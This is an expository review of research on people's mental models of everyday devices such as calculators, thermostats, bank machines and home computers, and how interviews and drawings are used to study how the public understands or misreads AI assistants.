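# Using mental-model research on everyday interfaces to find out how the public misreads AI

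## What a mental model is, and what it means to misread a system

A mental model is a person's inner picture of a system, used to explain what the system does and predict what it will do next. Someone who presses a lift button again to make the lift come sooner is using a mental model, and so is the engineer who knows that the second press does nothing. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and interface researchers have studied the mental models that people without technical training form of thermostats, calculators, bank machines, home computers and news feeds. Researchers now use the same methods to study AI assistants, which are products built on a large language model that answer requests in ordinary language and may also search, use tools or act for the user. People who expect too much of an assistant may act on a false answer, while those who expect too little may never ask for help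 it could have given.

### Where the idea came from

During the Second World War, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik studied how people cope with military control panels and cockpits. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that people think by turning outside events into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and turning the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will carry a train without building the bridge. Craik compared this to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. Such a model has to match the real thing only in the respects that matter at the moment. Craik added that because it differs from what it imitates, it is "bound somewhere to break down". The Science Museum Group, in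 its entry *Craik, Kenneth James William*, credits the book with introducing the concept of mental models, though the chapter that sets out the idea uses only the term "small-scale model".

Two books called *Mental Models* came out in 1983. Philip Johnson-Laird's was about reasoning in general. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) recalls that psychologists around 1980 believed people reason by formal rules, much like a logical calculus. He proposed instead that people imagine the possibilities that fit what they already know. The website *What are mental models?* explains the theory with the example of a ball on a table. Anyone who pictures the scene can see that the table is under the ball, whereas a logical formula for "the ball is on the table" is a string of symbols that doesn't show this.

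Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other book, which grew out of a 1980 workshop in San Diego. Its chapters deal with what people believe about particular things, such as electricity, heat, moving objects, Micronesian navigation and pocket calculators. Interface researchers mostly took this approach, studying what a user thinks a given machine is doing more than how thought works in general. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of how people picture AI systems and found that researchers still use the concept of a mental model in fragmented ways.

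### The device, the designer, the user and the researcher

The psychologist Donald Norman opens Gentner and Stevens's book with *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), which distinguishes four things. The first is the target system, *t*, such as a calculator. The second is the conceptual model, *C(t)*, an accurate and complete description of the calculator held by its designers or teachers. The third is the user's mental model of the calculator, *M(t)*. The fourth is the researcher's model of that mental model, *C(M(t))*.

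The notation guards against mistaking *C(M(t))* for *M(t)*. Nobody observes *M(t)*, so a researcher watches people, listens to them and writes down *C(M(t))*. Any finding of the form "users believe such-and-such" is therefore a reconstruction, and an error in it could be the researcher's own. Researchers call any procedure for getting at mental models elicitation. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as capturing people's reasoning about a system in a form that others can examine.

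Users never see the designer's conceptual model. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) points out that they build their own model from knobs, displays, manuals and error messages, which he calls the system image. If the system image is misleading, users can interpret it reasonably and still form a false mental model.

Norman observed people using calculators, text editors, digital watches, cameras and aircraft, some at length and others only informally. For the calculators, he asked experienced users to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems, and questioned them afterwards. They pressed the CLEAR key repeatedly. Some explained that a calculator has several registers (internal stores for numbers) and that the later presses clear the remaining ones. The simplest calculator in the study did need two presses, but people also cleared the more advanced ones, which needed no clearing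 before a new problem. One person balked at clearing the display in the middle of a problem for fear of wiping the registers as well. Another wrote partial results on paper because she feared she would "mess up the memory".

Norman concluded from such sessions that users' models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, mix up similar devices and have little ability to work through a model in their heads. They also have habits that they call superstitious. Norman did not think these habits foolish, because pressing CLEAR more often than necessary works on every calculator and spares the user from remembering what each one needs. Behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to belief. A person who says that the extra press is "just a superstition" does not hold a false theory about registers, even if the keystrokes suggest one. Norman also noticed that people felt unsure even of things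 they had right, so a study that records their answers but not their doubts misses part of the model.

### Running a model in the head

Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US National Research Council, found that writers on the subject often failed to say whose model they meant, or what it was a model of. They sort what users know about software into kinds. In their simplest case, many users of the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system, printed files by memorising two lines of near-nonsense and changing only the file name. Other users know several methods for reaching a goal and can choose between them, such as searching for a word that is far away in a document and scrolling to one that is close. Users can do all of this well without any idea of what goes on inside the computer.

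Carroll and Olson reserve "mental model" for knowledge richer than a memorised sequence. The user must know enough about the system's parts and processes to "mentally try out actions before choosing one to execute", which researchers call running the model. This is the same process as in Craik's bridge example, applied to a text editor. The difference from a memorised sequence hardly shows in routine use, but it becomes clear when the printer produces garbage or someone wants to do something new, because a person with a runnable model can work out a new action and explain why it should succeed.

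By that standard, many people may have no mental model of machines they use daily. In Norman's looser usage, which includes scraps of knowledge and rituals, nearly everyone has one. Researchers still dispute whether lay people hold coherent models at all. The advantage of the stricter definition is that researchers can test it. In a 1981 study that Carroll and Olson describe, Mayer and Bayman asked students experienced with calculators to predict the results of sequences of key presses. Despite their experience, the students disagreed about when the machine calculates. Some expected it to do so as soon as they pressed a number, others when they pressed an operation such as plus, and others only at the equals sign, so practice had not given them all a correct picture of the device.

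### Knowing how to use a thing and knowing how it works

Research on intelligent software uses a related distinction between functional models (knowledge of how a system behaves and how to use it) and structural models (knowledge of how it works inside). Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) make this distinction in *Tell Me More?*, a study of a music recommender.

Norman's refrigerator, from the 1986 chapter, shows the difference between a functional and a structural model. It had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, one control labelled for each, and an instruction plate listing which pair of settings to use for a colder freezer or warmer fresh food. A person who follows the plate has a functional model, which is enough for most purposes. A person who goes by the labels alone would picture two separate coolers, turn one control, and discover a day later that the other compartment had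 changed temperature too. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. That is a structural model, and it explains why each control affects both compartments. Norman had to guess at it, even though he owned the refrigerator and studied such things professionally, because the labels concealed the mechanism and the 24-hour wait for each result made experimenting nearly useless.

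Kulesza and colleagues note that structural knowledge matters most when something goes wrong, since knowing how to use a computer does not help much when it will not switch on. According to *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, people find structural models hard to acquire from use alone. Few people have been taught how AI assistants work, so the public's structural models of them are probably poor even where its functional models are decent. The review by Sanchez et al. found that, besides structural and functional models, some studies of AI look for analogies, in which people liken the system to something familiar, and for views of it as a kind of human being.

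### How an AI assistant produces an answer

Judging lay beliefs about assistants requires a conceptual model to compare them with, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) provides a short one. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then adjust the same weights by training it on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. The weights stay fixed while people use the product. When someone types a request, the product combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some saved notes about the user. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token; the product picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete.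 Many assistants now also search the web and use other tools. The model writes a search query or command token by token, the product runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An answer may therefore rest on a web page that the assistant fetched seconds earlier and that was not used in its training.

### Two ways of being wrong

A mechanism error is a false belief about how a system produces its results. A capability error is a false expectation, too high or too low, about what a system can or will do. Researchers need a separate reference standard to judge lay beliefs of each kind: an expert account, such as Lin's, for mechanism and measured performance for capability.

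Suppose Ruth and Daniel use the same assistant. Ruth believes that the company's staff have written out millions of answers and that the assistant picks the closest. She is entirely wrong, but after a year of use she knows that it writes a good letter of complaint and sometimes gets the details of her local buses wrong. Given fifty everyday requests, she could predict fairly accurately which would go well. Daniel can explain correctly how developers trained the model, how it builds a reply and when it searches. But he assumes that no such program could find the fault in his long spreadsheet, so he never asks, though it would have found the fault in a minute. Ruth has a mechanism error and hardly any capability error, while Daniel has the reverse. He could as easily have overestimated the assistant, for example by letting it book a flight without checking the date.

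Ruth's case is less unusual than it looks. Researchers who studied calculators used the term "surrogate" for a model that gives the same outputs as the real device but works differently. Carroll and Olson note that a perfect surrogate always predicts the device's behavior correctly but cannot explain it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the simpler example of a novice who thinks that a computer just remembers whatever was typed once somebody presses "save". This model is crude, but the novice can use it to predict correctly that switching off without saving will lose the work.

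The public has a similar trouble to Daniel's with the phrase "just autocomplete", which Lin treats as a folk theory. In studies of lay users, a folk theory is a mental model that a social group shares and has learned from experience or conversation, such as the beliefs about home thermostats that Willett Kempton collected in interviews. Lin extends the term to experts, who can hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Lin grants that the phrase accurately describes the mechanism, because the model does predict the next token. People go wrong when they infer from it what the whole product can do. GeneGPT, which connected the early OpenAI model Codex to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The opposite folk theory, that the assistant is a sort of person, leads people to mistake one striking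 performance for steady competence.

Underestimating what a system can do can also be risky. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that an AI coding assistant cannot read the files named in a project's ".gitignore", a list of files that version-control software should leave out. The assistant can read them, so the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company. An interview might reveal this belief, but showing that it is false requires checking what the assistant actually does.

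### The kinds of evidence

The same proposal warns that every method of elicitation carries its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. The methods also answer different questions:

- Interviews: how do people explain a system in their own words?
- Drawings: what parts do people think a system has, and where do they place them?
- Teaching experiments: does a correct account of the mechanism help people use a device?
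- Prediction tasks, in which people say in advance how a system will perform and researchers score them against what it does: how far off are their expectations, and in which direction?
- Studies of daily use: which beliefs guide what people do, and what makes them change their minds?
- Surveys: how many people hold a given belief?

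## Interviews about thermostats, home computers and chatbots

The obvious way to find out how people picture a machine is to ask them. How well this works depends on the question, as the anthropologist Willett Kempton found when he interviewed people in Michigan about their heating. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) chose the thermostat because engineers understand it well and householders are never tested on it, so their beliefs come almost entirely from experience and from each other. Many householders adjust it more than once a day, so they must be using some theory. Adjusting it also amounts to turning one dial, which a machine can record.

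Kempton first interviewed 30 households about energy management in general, but often learned little about thermostats. He then held eight interviews with 12 people that focused on warmth and how they controlled it. His data on behaviour came from researchers at Princeton University, who had fitted 26 identical New Jersey townhouses with devices that logged the thermostat setting every hour for two years. Kempton had no interviews with the families who lived there, so his evidence on beliefs and behaviour came from different people.

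### Two theories of one dial

People who hold what Kempton calls the feedback theory think the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but not harder. A Michigan farmer explained that once the house gets to the chosen temperature "she'll kick off automatically", and that the furnace then goes on and off to keep it there. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct.

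People who hold the valve theory think that the dial works like a tap or the knob on a gas ring: the further you turn it, the more heat comes out per minute. A thermostat can't do this, because all it contains is a switch that is either on or off. The valve theory is therefore a plain mechanism error. Even so, people get on with it surprisingly well. The two theories give different answers to several questions that come up in any cold house:

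| Question | Valve theory | Feedback theory | What happens in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a cold house heat up faster at a higher setting? | Yes | No | The furnace works no harder, but someone coming in from outside feels warm sooner |
| Does the dial need turning up in colder weather? | Yes | No | Often yes, because some rooms get colder than others |
| Does a higher setting use more fuel? | Yes | It gives no direct answer | Yes |
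| Does turning the dial down at night save fuel? | Yes | Some who hold it say no | Yes |
| Does the dial need frequent adjustment? | Yes | No | No |

The valve theory works well for comfort because a person who comes in from the cold does not feel warm as soon as the air reaches the right temperature. Clothes and skin take time to heat, and the body keeps losing warmth to cold walls and furniture. Overheating the air for a while and then turning the dial back is more comfortable, and valve theorists do this, though feedback theorists see no point in it. Kempton based this argument on a thought experiment about standing near a wood stove, and he acknowledged that a full analysis would have to measure the size of the effects.

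Valve theorists are right that a higher thermostat setting uses more fuel, but for the wrong reason. They think the setting opens the valve wider, when in fact a warmer house loses more heat through its walls and roof. Feedback theorists can be badly wrong about fuel use. One woman told Kempton that her husband would argue at length that turning the thermostat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the house by morning. He understood the thermostat better than any valve theorist, but he lacked a second theory, about how a house loses heat, from which he could have worked out that a cooler house loses less all night. He is a real-life counterpart of Daniel, who could explain how an AI assistant works but was wrong about what it could do with his spreadsheet.

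Kempton concluded that converting everybody to the feedback theory would waste far more fuel than it saved. People would fiddle with the dial less and would forget to turn it back down less often, but some would lose their reason for lowering it at night. Experts prefer the feedback theory partly because a learner can get from it to the full engineering account by adding details, while someone who holds the valve theory has to give up its central idea first. That is a good reason for a teacher to prefer the feedback theory, but it doesn't show that the theory serves a householder better.

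### How Bill explained what he said he did not know

The clearest example of a valve theorist was a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. When asked how the thermostat works, Bill said he could not describe it technically. He called himself ignorant about such devices and said that somebody had explained them to him once or twice, but he had forgotten. An interviewer who stopped there would have recorded that Bill had no mental model of his thermostat.

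Kempton instead asked Bill to explain how the thermostat worked in relation to what he did with it, and Bill started at once. He assumed "some kind of linear relationship" between the position of the lever and the output of the heating system. He compared it to the accelerator of a car, where pushing harder sends more fuel into the engine and makes it run faster. His evidence was a childhood memory that the vents felt more or less hot at different settings.

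Kempton then asked Bill what he would do in various situations, such as feeling cold on a cold day. Bill said he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air out fast, then turn it down. But he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful, and that one really ought to choose the final setting and put up with the cold until the house warmed up. When Bill followed that feeling, he used the thermostat exactly as someone who held the feedback theory would, and only his explanation showed that he held a different one.

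A question about steady temperatures showed the difference more clearly. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat keeps the house at an even temperature by itself. Bill thought he had to do this himself by finding the setting at which the heat coming in equalled the heat "somehow disappearing". Someone who believes that will keep adjusting the dial.

Kempton also asked which other devices were like the thermostat. He suggested a gas burner, and Bill agreed and added electric mixers, the accelerator again and the tap. Bill ruled out the light switch, which he called "a more binary kind of process", although it is closer to what a thermostat contains than his other examples are. The devices he rejected are as informative as those he accepted, because they show the limits of his theory.

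Finally, Kempton examined figures of speech, using a method from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. Some people said that the thermostat felt too cold, and the farmer called the furnace "she". Kempton inferred that feedback theorists picture a little person inside who feels the temperature and works a switch. So the people in this study who talked about the machine as if it were alive were the ones who understood roughly how it worked. Similarly, when users of a chatbot say that it "thinks" or "decided" something, their language does not by itself show that they misunderstand it.

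Bill's description, his reported habits and his comparisons were consistent with one another. Kempton offered this as evidence against the physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa, who held that apparent lay theories are really collections of separate intuitions, each triggered by a familiar kind of situation. But Bill's theory needed an exception. His parents' furnace had gone on and off at night with nobody touching it, so he suggested that more sophisticated systems might regulate themselves. When Kempton discussed the analysis with him seven months later, Bill said that the questioning had "forced" the feedback idea on him, that he had since forgotten it, and that he had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Interviews can therefore create some of the beliefs they record. They can also show how hard a belief is to change. Three feedback theorists told Kempton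 that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a husband or wife out of turning the dial up to heat the house faster.

### From twelve people to a quarter or half of a country

Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. He had no national survey, so he relied on three small sources. At least five of his own 12 interviewees (about 42%) gave some of the theory, and two of them gave it in full. In Wales, researchers asked residents of 38 new rural houses whether a cold house would reach the desired warmth quicker with the thermostat turned up full, and 62% said it would. In an unpublished survey, Dedre Gentner and Yvette Tenney asked 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to imagine entering a cold house and wanting it warm as soon as possible. Between 24% and 46% would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted.

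The student figure is a range because the proportion of apparent valve theorists nearly doubled depending on which comparable situations the earlier questions covered. Perhaps many students had no settled view of the thermostat and based one on whatever device they had just been thinking about. Both surveys have another problem, which is that someone can turn the dial past the desired temperature without imagining a valve, simply from having noticed that a cold person feels better sooner that way. Kempton's own account of comfort explains why this happens. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question to distinguish these people from valve theorists, but a questionnaire with one item on heating cannot.

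Kempton's estimate was reasonable given the data he had, and he called for more. He also suspected, again without formal evidence, that most people hold some combination of the two theories. If so, it is a mistake to count valve theorists and feedback theorists as separate groups.

The New Jersey records show when people changed their thermostats but not why. In one of the two houses that Kempton describes, the setting changed around eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, when people would be getting up, going out or eating. At other times it could stay the same for days. In the other house, somebody moved the dial at least once an hour whenever anyone was likely to be awake, and the settings ranged from 61 to 85°F over the two years. Kempton attributed the first pattern to the feedback theory and the second to the valve theory. He conceded in a footnote that a family quarrelling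 over the temperature could also have produced the frequent changes.

A later British study had much more data on behaviour but ran into the same problem. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) examined 12 months of settings from smart radiator valves in 47 care-home flats. Of the households, 24.5% hardly touched the controls. Another 49% adjusted them when the weather changed, which the researchers considered comparable to how people with a feedback model behave. The remaining 26.5% followed their own strategies, which the researchers attributed to a lack of understanding.

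But Kempton had linked adjusting for the weather to the valve theory. In his account, valve theorists think a colder day calls for a higher setting, while feedback theorists expect the thermostat to take care of it. So turning the dial up in cold weather counted as a sign of the valve theory in 1986 and of the feedback theory in 2022. Either reading could be right, since a resident might turn a radiator up on a frosty day because of a draught, a habit or a theory, and the reason can't be determined from a year of records. Other research in UK homes suggests that the two theories also don't cover how people understand a heating system with several controls, because they think of some controls as timers or simple on-off switches.

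### Bank machines, viruses and hackers

In *A Descriptive Study of Mental Models* (1991), the psychologist Stephen Payne interviewed people about bank machines, which they used often but whose workings were mostly hidden. He asked about ordinary details, such as what information the strip on the card holds and why the machine pauses during a transaction. The pause is a good topic because everybody has noticed it and nothing on the machine explains it. People's accounts differed widely, for instance on how much the card itself stored and how much the machine had to fetch from a central computer. Many used analogies, and some of the explanations seem to have been put together during the interview.

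This makes Payne's results harder to interpret than Bill's. Bill had been heating his house according to the valve theory for years, whereas a bank customer can withdraw cash every week without ever wondering what is on the card. When an interviewer asks, the customer works out a sensible answer. That answer shows what the customer would assume if the matter became important, but not that they had assumed it before the interview or that it had influenced how they used the machine.

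Wrong beliefs could do more damage with home computers than with thermostats. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed 33 home computer users to find out why people ignored expert advice that was free and easy to find. In the later interviews he used hypothetical situations, much as Kempton had, asking people what it would mean to find a virus on their computer or learn that a hacker had got into it, and what they would do. He identified eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers.

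The four models of viruses led people to different precautions:

- Some people knew only that viruses were bad. They could not say what a virus did or how it arrived, so they had little basis for choosing between precautions.
- Others thought of a virus as buggy software, a program that behaves badly. One catches it by installing it, so a person who is careful about downloads has little need of antivirus software.
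- A third group saw viruses as mischief that makes a computer crash or display strange messages. They worried about clicking on the wrong thing or visiting disreputable websites.
- Those who believed that viruses support crime expected them to collect personal information quietly. Because such a virus would show no symptoms, they saw good reason to run antivirus scans regularly.

The most important part of people's beliefs about hackers was whom they thought hackers targeted. Some imagined young show-offs who damage computers the way vandals spray graffiti, and others imagined burglars looking for any machine with financial details on it. On either view, an ordinary household could be a victim, so it made sense to keep intruders out. Other people believed that hackers go after "big fish", meaning the rich and important, or that they are contractors who steal large databases for criminals.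 People who believed either of these could conclude that hackers had no interest in their home computer and that most security advice was meant for somebody else.

They were reasoning well from a false premise. Wash points out that botnets, networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use to attack third parties, exploit this kind of gap in understanding. The attacker may only want the use of the computer, in which case a person with nothing valuable stored on it is as good a target as anyone. Because the harm falls on strangers, the owner may never have the bad experience that would correct the belief.

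Wrong models can also be useful in home computer security, as they were with heating. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, Wash and Rader (2011) argue that non-technical users can protect themselves without learning to think like security experts. Someone who pictures a hacker as a burglar trying the door of every house has a poor idea of automated attacks, but will still secure their computer. Wash and Rader propose encouraging models that lead to good decisions, whether or not the models are accurate. A similar question for AI assistants is whether users are better off with a true account of language models or a false one that gets them to check the answers that need checking.

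Wash chose his interviewees for variety, so his study can show that a "big fish" model exists but not how common it is. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, later surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users about their beliefs and precautions. Many respondents held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and they were the least likely to say they protected themselves. An interviewer looking for folk models can easily miss such weak beliefs, because the vaguest interviews yield the least to write about.

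### What people say about AI assistants

Brachman and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about an "agentic" chatbot, one that can take some steps on its own to answer a request. They had 24 employees of a large international technology company use it to look for information. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study, 17 of the 24 talked about search when they described how the chatbot worked, and nine mentioned large language models or similar concepts, so at least two mentioned both. Most of them explained the chatbot in terms of an older technology, as Bill did with his accelerator.

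It is less clear whether that was a mistake than it was for Bill, because this chatbot did search, so comparing it to a search engine was partly right. The comparison misleads people if they think a chatbot produces its answer the way a search engine produces its results. The chatbot composes new text, which may not match what it found. Asking people what kind of system it is won't show whether they understand this, but a hypothetical situation like Kempton's might. An interviewer could ask what the chatbot will do if none of the documents covers the person's question. Someone who thinks the chatbot only searches should expect no results, while someone who knows that a language model writes the reply should allow for a fluent answer that no document supports.

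The employees also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. Many judged a response more by simple signs such as its length than by the credibility of its sources, and they were highly confident in incorrect answers. This is a capability error in which people overestimate the chatbot, and researchers could find it only because they could check the answers. An employee who says in an interview that the chatbot is usually reliable might be right, so the error shows only when the employee is sure of a particular answer that is false.

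The wider public seems to find it harder to say anything about the mechanism. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research organisation concerned with news and technology, interviewed people in two countries who use chatbots for information. The interviewees lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and produce language, and they treated cited and linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. We can't infer much from the missing vocabulary, since Bill lacked it too and turned out to have a detailed theory. Some researchers get round this problem by asking people to draw. The belief about sources is more revealing because it is tied to something people do with the answer. Researchers could also test it by showing people an answer with a genuine link to a page that doesn't support it.

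Researchers can also get people to explain a system by letting it fail in front of them. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and experience its "nonsensical hallucinations", or replies that made no sense given the request. They then interviewed the participants about what had happened. Those who had a computer science background or had used language models consistently interpreted the nonsense as an error, while novices interpreted it as something the model was doing of its own accord.

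The failures also abruptly changed how participants saw the system as a whole. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but afterwards it seemed either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. People could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same output about what the system might do next, depending on what they already believed. Rephrasing the request and carrying on is sensible if the output was an error, but if the system acted on its own, rephrasing may be pointless and there is some reason to stop.

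Kempton's farmer called the furnace "she" and understood it well, so a novice who says that ChatGPT started acting up may also be speaking loosely. A follow-up question could help here too, such as whether the same request would have produced the same sort of nonsense for anyone who typed it. The impression may also fade. Bill held a feedback theory for the length of a conversation, and people who have just watched a normally polite chatbot produce gibberish may be more alarmed than they will be a month later. Rapp and colleagues do show that prior experience affects how people explain a failure, so users may draw different lessons from the same visible mistake.

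### Handing over a project

The AI systems in those studies answered requests more or less while the user waited. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at work that an AI does alone for hours or days, where the user has to set out everything in advance. The researchers interviewed 16 of their colleagues at Google DeepMind, including software engineers, researchers and designers, who all had extensive experience with longer-running AI tools.

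Each participant imagined being a manager with a new team member, thought of a project that would take a few months, and described it in two documents, one for a human colleague and one for a competent AI that could write and run code, search the internet and write documents. They had 20 minutes for each document, and the order varied between participants so that practice would not favour either one. Nobody told them how to write for either reader. Researchers then interviewed them about why the documents differed.

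The documents for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the human 175. For a colleague, participants gave the purpose of the project and some possible directions, tried to make the project sound attractive, and left the rest open. The researchers compare this to handing over a compass. For the AI, all 16 specified the outputs they wanted, in some cases down to a template, and many added a list of sources to use or points at which the AI had to stop and report. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, told the AI to consult the city's building and planning departments, among many other things. For a human, he would have kept only the first two paragraphs, because he "shouldn't hire" a professional who did not know to go to the planning department.

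In the interviews, participants described the AI as taking instructions literally and missing their intent. One feared that if he told it only to use a database, it would choose a powerful one that would be very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Another assumed that it would "steamroll right ahead" when it should stop and ask. Participants also thought its capacity was practically limitless. One who designed a contest between several pairs of AI agents said she was assuming that "these agents are free and their time is free". Petridis and colleagues suspect that this belief came from working for a large technology company, where employees seldom see what the computing costs.

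The comparison with a colleague serves a similar purpose to Kempton's question about taps and light switches. If participants had written only for the AI, a detailed list of outputs might have reflected only a liking for detailed lists. Because the same people wrote half as much for a human, the extra instructions are evidence of how they see AI, though not enough to establish exactly what that view is. Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR more often than they needed to because an extra press took no real effort, and an extra paragraph of instructions is also an easy precaution. In the interviews, several participants said they wanted the compulsory reports partly to slow the AI down so that they could keep up with it. Someone reading only the document would have mistaken this worry about speed for distrust of the AI's judgement.

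Most of these beliefs are low expectations, which is notable in a group of enthusiasts. The study cannot show whether they were too low, because no AI carried out any of the projects. The researchers could have tested this by giving an AI both of a participant's documents and comparing the results. Participants had Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in mind, which newer models have since surpassed. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the need for step-by-step instructions to fade as AI gets better at inferring what people want. Users who learned to write such instructions for an older model may keep doing so. They would get acceptable results and have no occasion to find out that half as many instructions would have been enough.

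### Which questions travel, and where interviews stop

Most of Kempton's interview techniques also suit research on AI assistants, including posing hypothetical situations and asking people to compare the assistant with a search engine or a human colleague. His most useful technique was to ask people how they used the device after they had said that they didn't understand it. Someone who says "I have no idea how ChatGPT works" may still have firm views on whether to tell it the same thing twice. This technique may matter more for AI than it did for thermostats, because people know that there are experts on AI and that they are not among them. Kempton noticed that even members of his audiences at talks seemed inhibited about asking questions, for fear of revealing a wrong theory of the thermostat.

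Interview studies of chatbots are harder to compare with one another. Sanchez and colleagues class interviews as a method the researcher leads, unlike thinking aloud, which the participant leads. The results therefore depend partly on what the researcher asks. Rapp's novices described a system with a will of its own, while Petridis's professionals described one that executes instructions blindly. The novices had just seen an old chatbot produce nonsense, and the professionals were planning months of work for a newer one. The difference could come from the people, the systems or the questions, so it doesn't establish that people move from the first view to the second as they gain experience.

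None of these studies can show how common a belief is. Interviews with 24 employees or 33 computer owners are enough to discover that people think of chatbots as search engines or of hackers as vandals, and they are good at finding beliefs that no researcher would have thought to put in a questionnaire. But proportions in such samples are a poor guide to the public. In one technology company, 17 of 24 people mentioned search, which does not imply that 71% of the public would. Petridis and colleagues also deliberately chose people who were ahead of the public, because they expected everyone else to meet the same problems later.

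An interview also cannot establish that a belief guides what someone does. Bill believed in a quick way to heat a house but sometimes didn't use it because he disapproved of it. In the chatbot study by Brachman and colleagues, 16 participants wanted more details about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of them opened the details on offer. CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* reports that interviewees expressed concern about privacy and surveillance but that their behaviour did not strongly reflect it. All of these people may have been sincere. Someone can care about privacy, for example, but care more about getting a quick answer.

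Records of behaviour can supply some of the detail that people forget in interviews. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on 10,536 messages that 36 students exchanged with ChatGPT over more than a year, which no student could have recalled for an interviewer. But without interviews, researchers have to guess at the beliefs behind the messages, as they did with the radiator settings. A stronger design is to record people's behaviour and interview the same people, which Kempton could not do in 1986.

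## Drawings of the internet, voice assistants and chatbots

People who can't explain in words how a chatbot works can often still draw something. In conversation they can say "it goes into the system" and stop there, but on paper they have to draw a box for the system and decide where the arrow out of it leads. Researchers mostly use drawings for systems whose workings nobody can see. Kempton's householders could have taken the cover off the thermostat, but the computers that run ChatGPT are in buildings its users will never visit.

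### From a task to a coded diagram

Most studies follow a similar procedure, and *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes its interview script. The researcher starts with a concrete task, in this case using a chatbot to book a hotel in New York for one night in December. The interviewer then asks the participant to draw what happened, focusing on which entities (companies or programs, for example) took part and how they collected, passed on and used the participant's data between login and booking. Participants think aloud while they draw, then explain the finished diagram and say which parts worry them. The researchers later mark the entities and data flows on each drawing, compare it with the transcript, add anything the participant mentioned but did not draw, and sort the results into types.

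Participants' explanations matter as much as their drawings. One man drew Google's chatbot Gemini but left Google out, explaining that he was "putting Gemini AI and Google as the one and the same". Without that explanation, his drawing would suggest that he had forgotten the company.

In *Control and Understanding in Malicious and Benign Software*, Spero, Stojmenović and colleagues chose diagrams because verbal reports can lose spatial information, which is important to mental models. Someone describing a message's route may never say whether the company is between them and the hotel or off to one side, but they have to decide when they draw it.

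What people draw also depends on what the researcher asks for. In *How do employees imagine AI they want to work with*, Straka, Koch and colleagues (2023) used drawings to study what kind of AI employees would like as a coworker. A smiling robot would be a sensible response to that request, so it would not be evidence that the person who drew it believes a robot is answering them when they use AI.

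Sanchez et al. found that researchers choose an elicitation method based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models. The two chatbot studies discussed below, for example, both borrowed drawing from earlier work on privacy to learn what people think happens to their personal data. As a result, researchers have learned more from drawings about where people think their words go than about what people think a chatbot can do.

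### The internet on paper

In *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, one of the best-known drawing studies in privacy research, Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015) asked 28 people to draw how the internet works. Some had a background in computer science or a related field. The others pictured the internet more simply, as more or less a single service that takes requests and sends things back. They left out many of the organisations and network layers that the technically trained participants included.

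People with more detailed models saw more threats to their privacy, possibly because they knew where on the route somebody could intercept a message. But Kang and colleagues found no direct relationship between technical background and what people did to protect themselves. Their sample of 28 is too small to rule out a modest one. The link might be weak because encrypting a message is a nuisance even for people who know exactly where it is exposed. Also, some of the beliefs that affect precautions wouldn't appear in a diagram of a network, such as the view among Wash's computer owners that hackers only go after "big fish".

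### The empty middle of a voice assistant

The speaker in the kitchen is only a small part of a voice assistant such as Alexa, so people can differ about where the assistant is, a question that hardly comes up with a thermostat. *Hey Alexa, Where Are You?*, a drawing study by Sunok Lee and Sangsu Lee (2022) cited by Sanchez and colleagues, examined people's mental models of the environments surrounding conversational agents. Such a study can show whether someone places the assistant in the speaker, in the room or in a company's computers. People who disagree about that may also disagree about who is listening.

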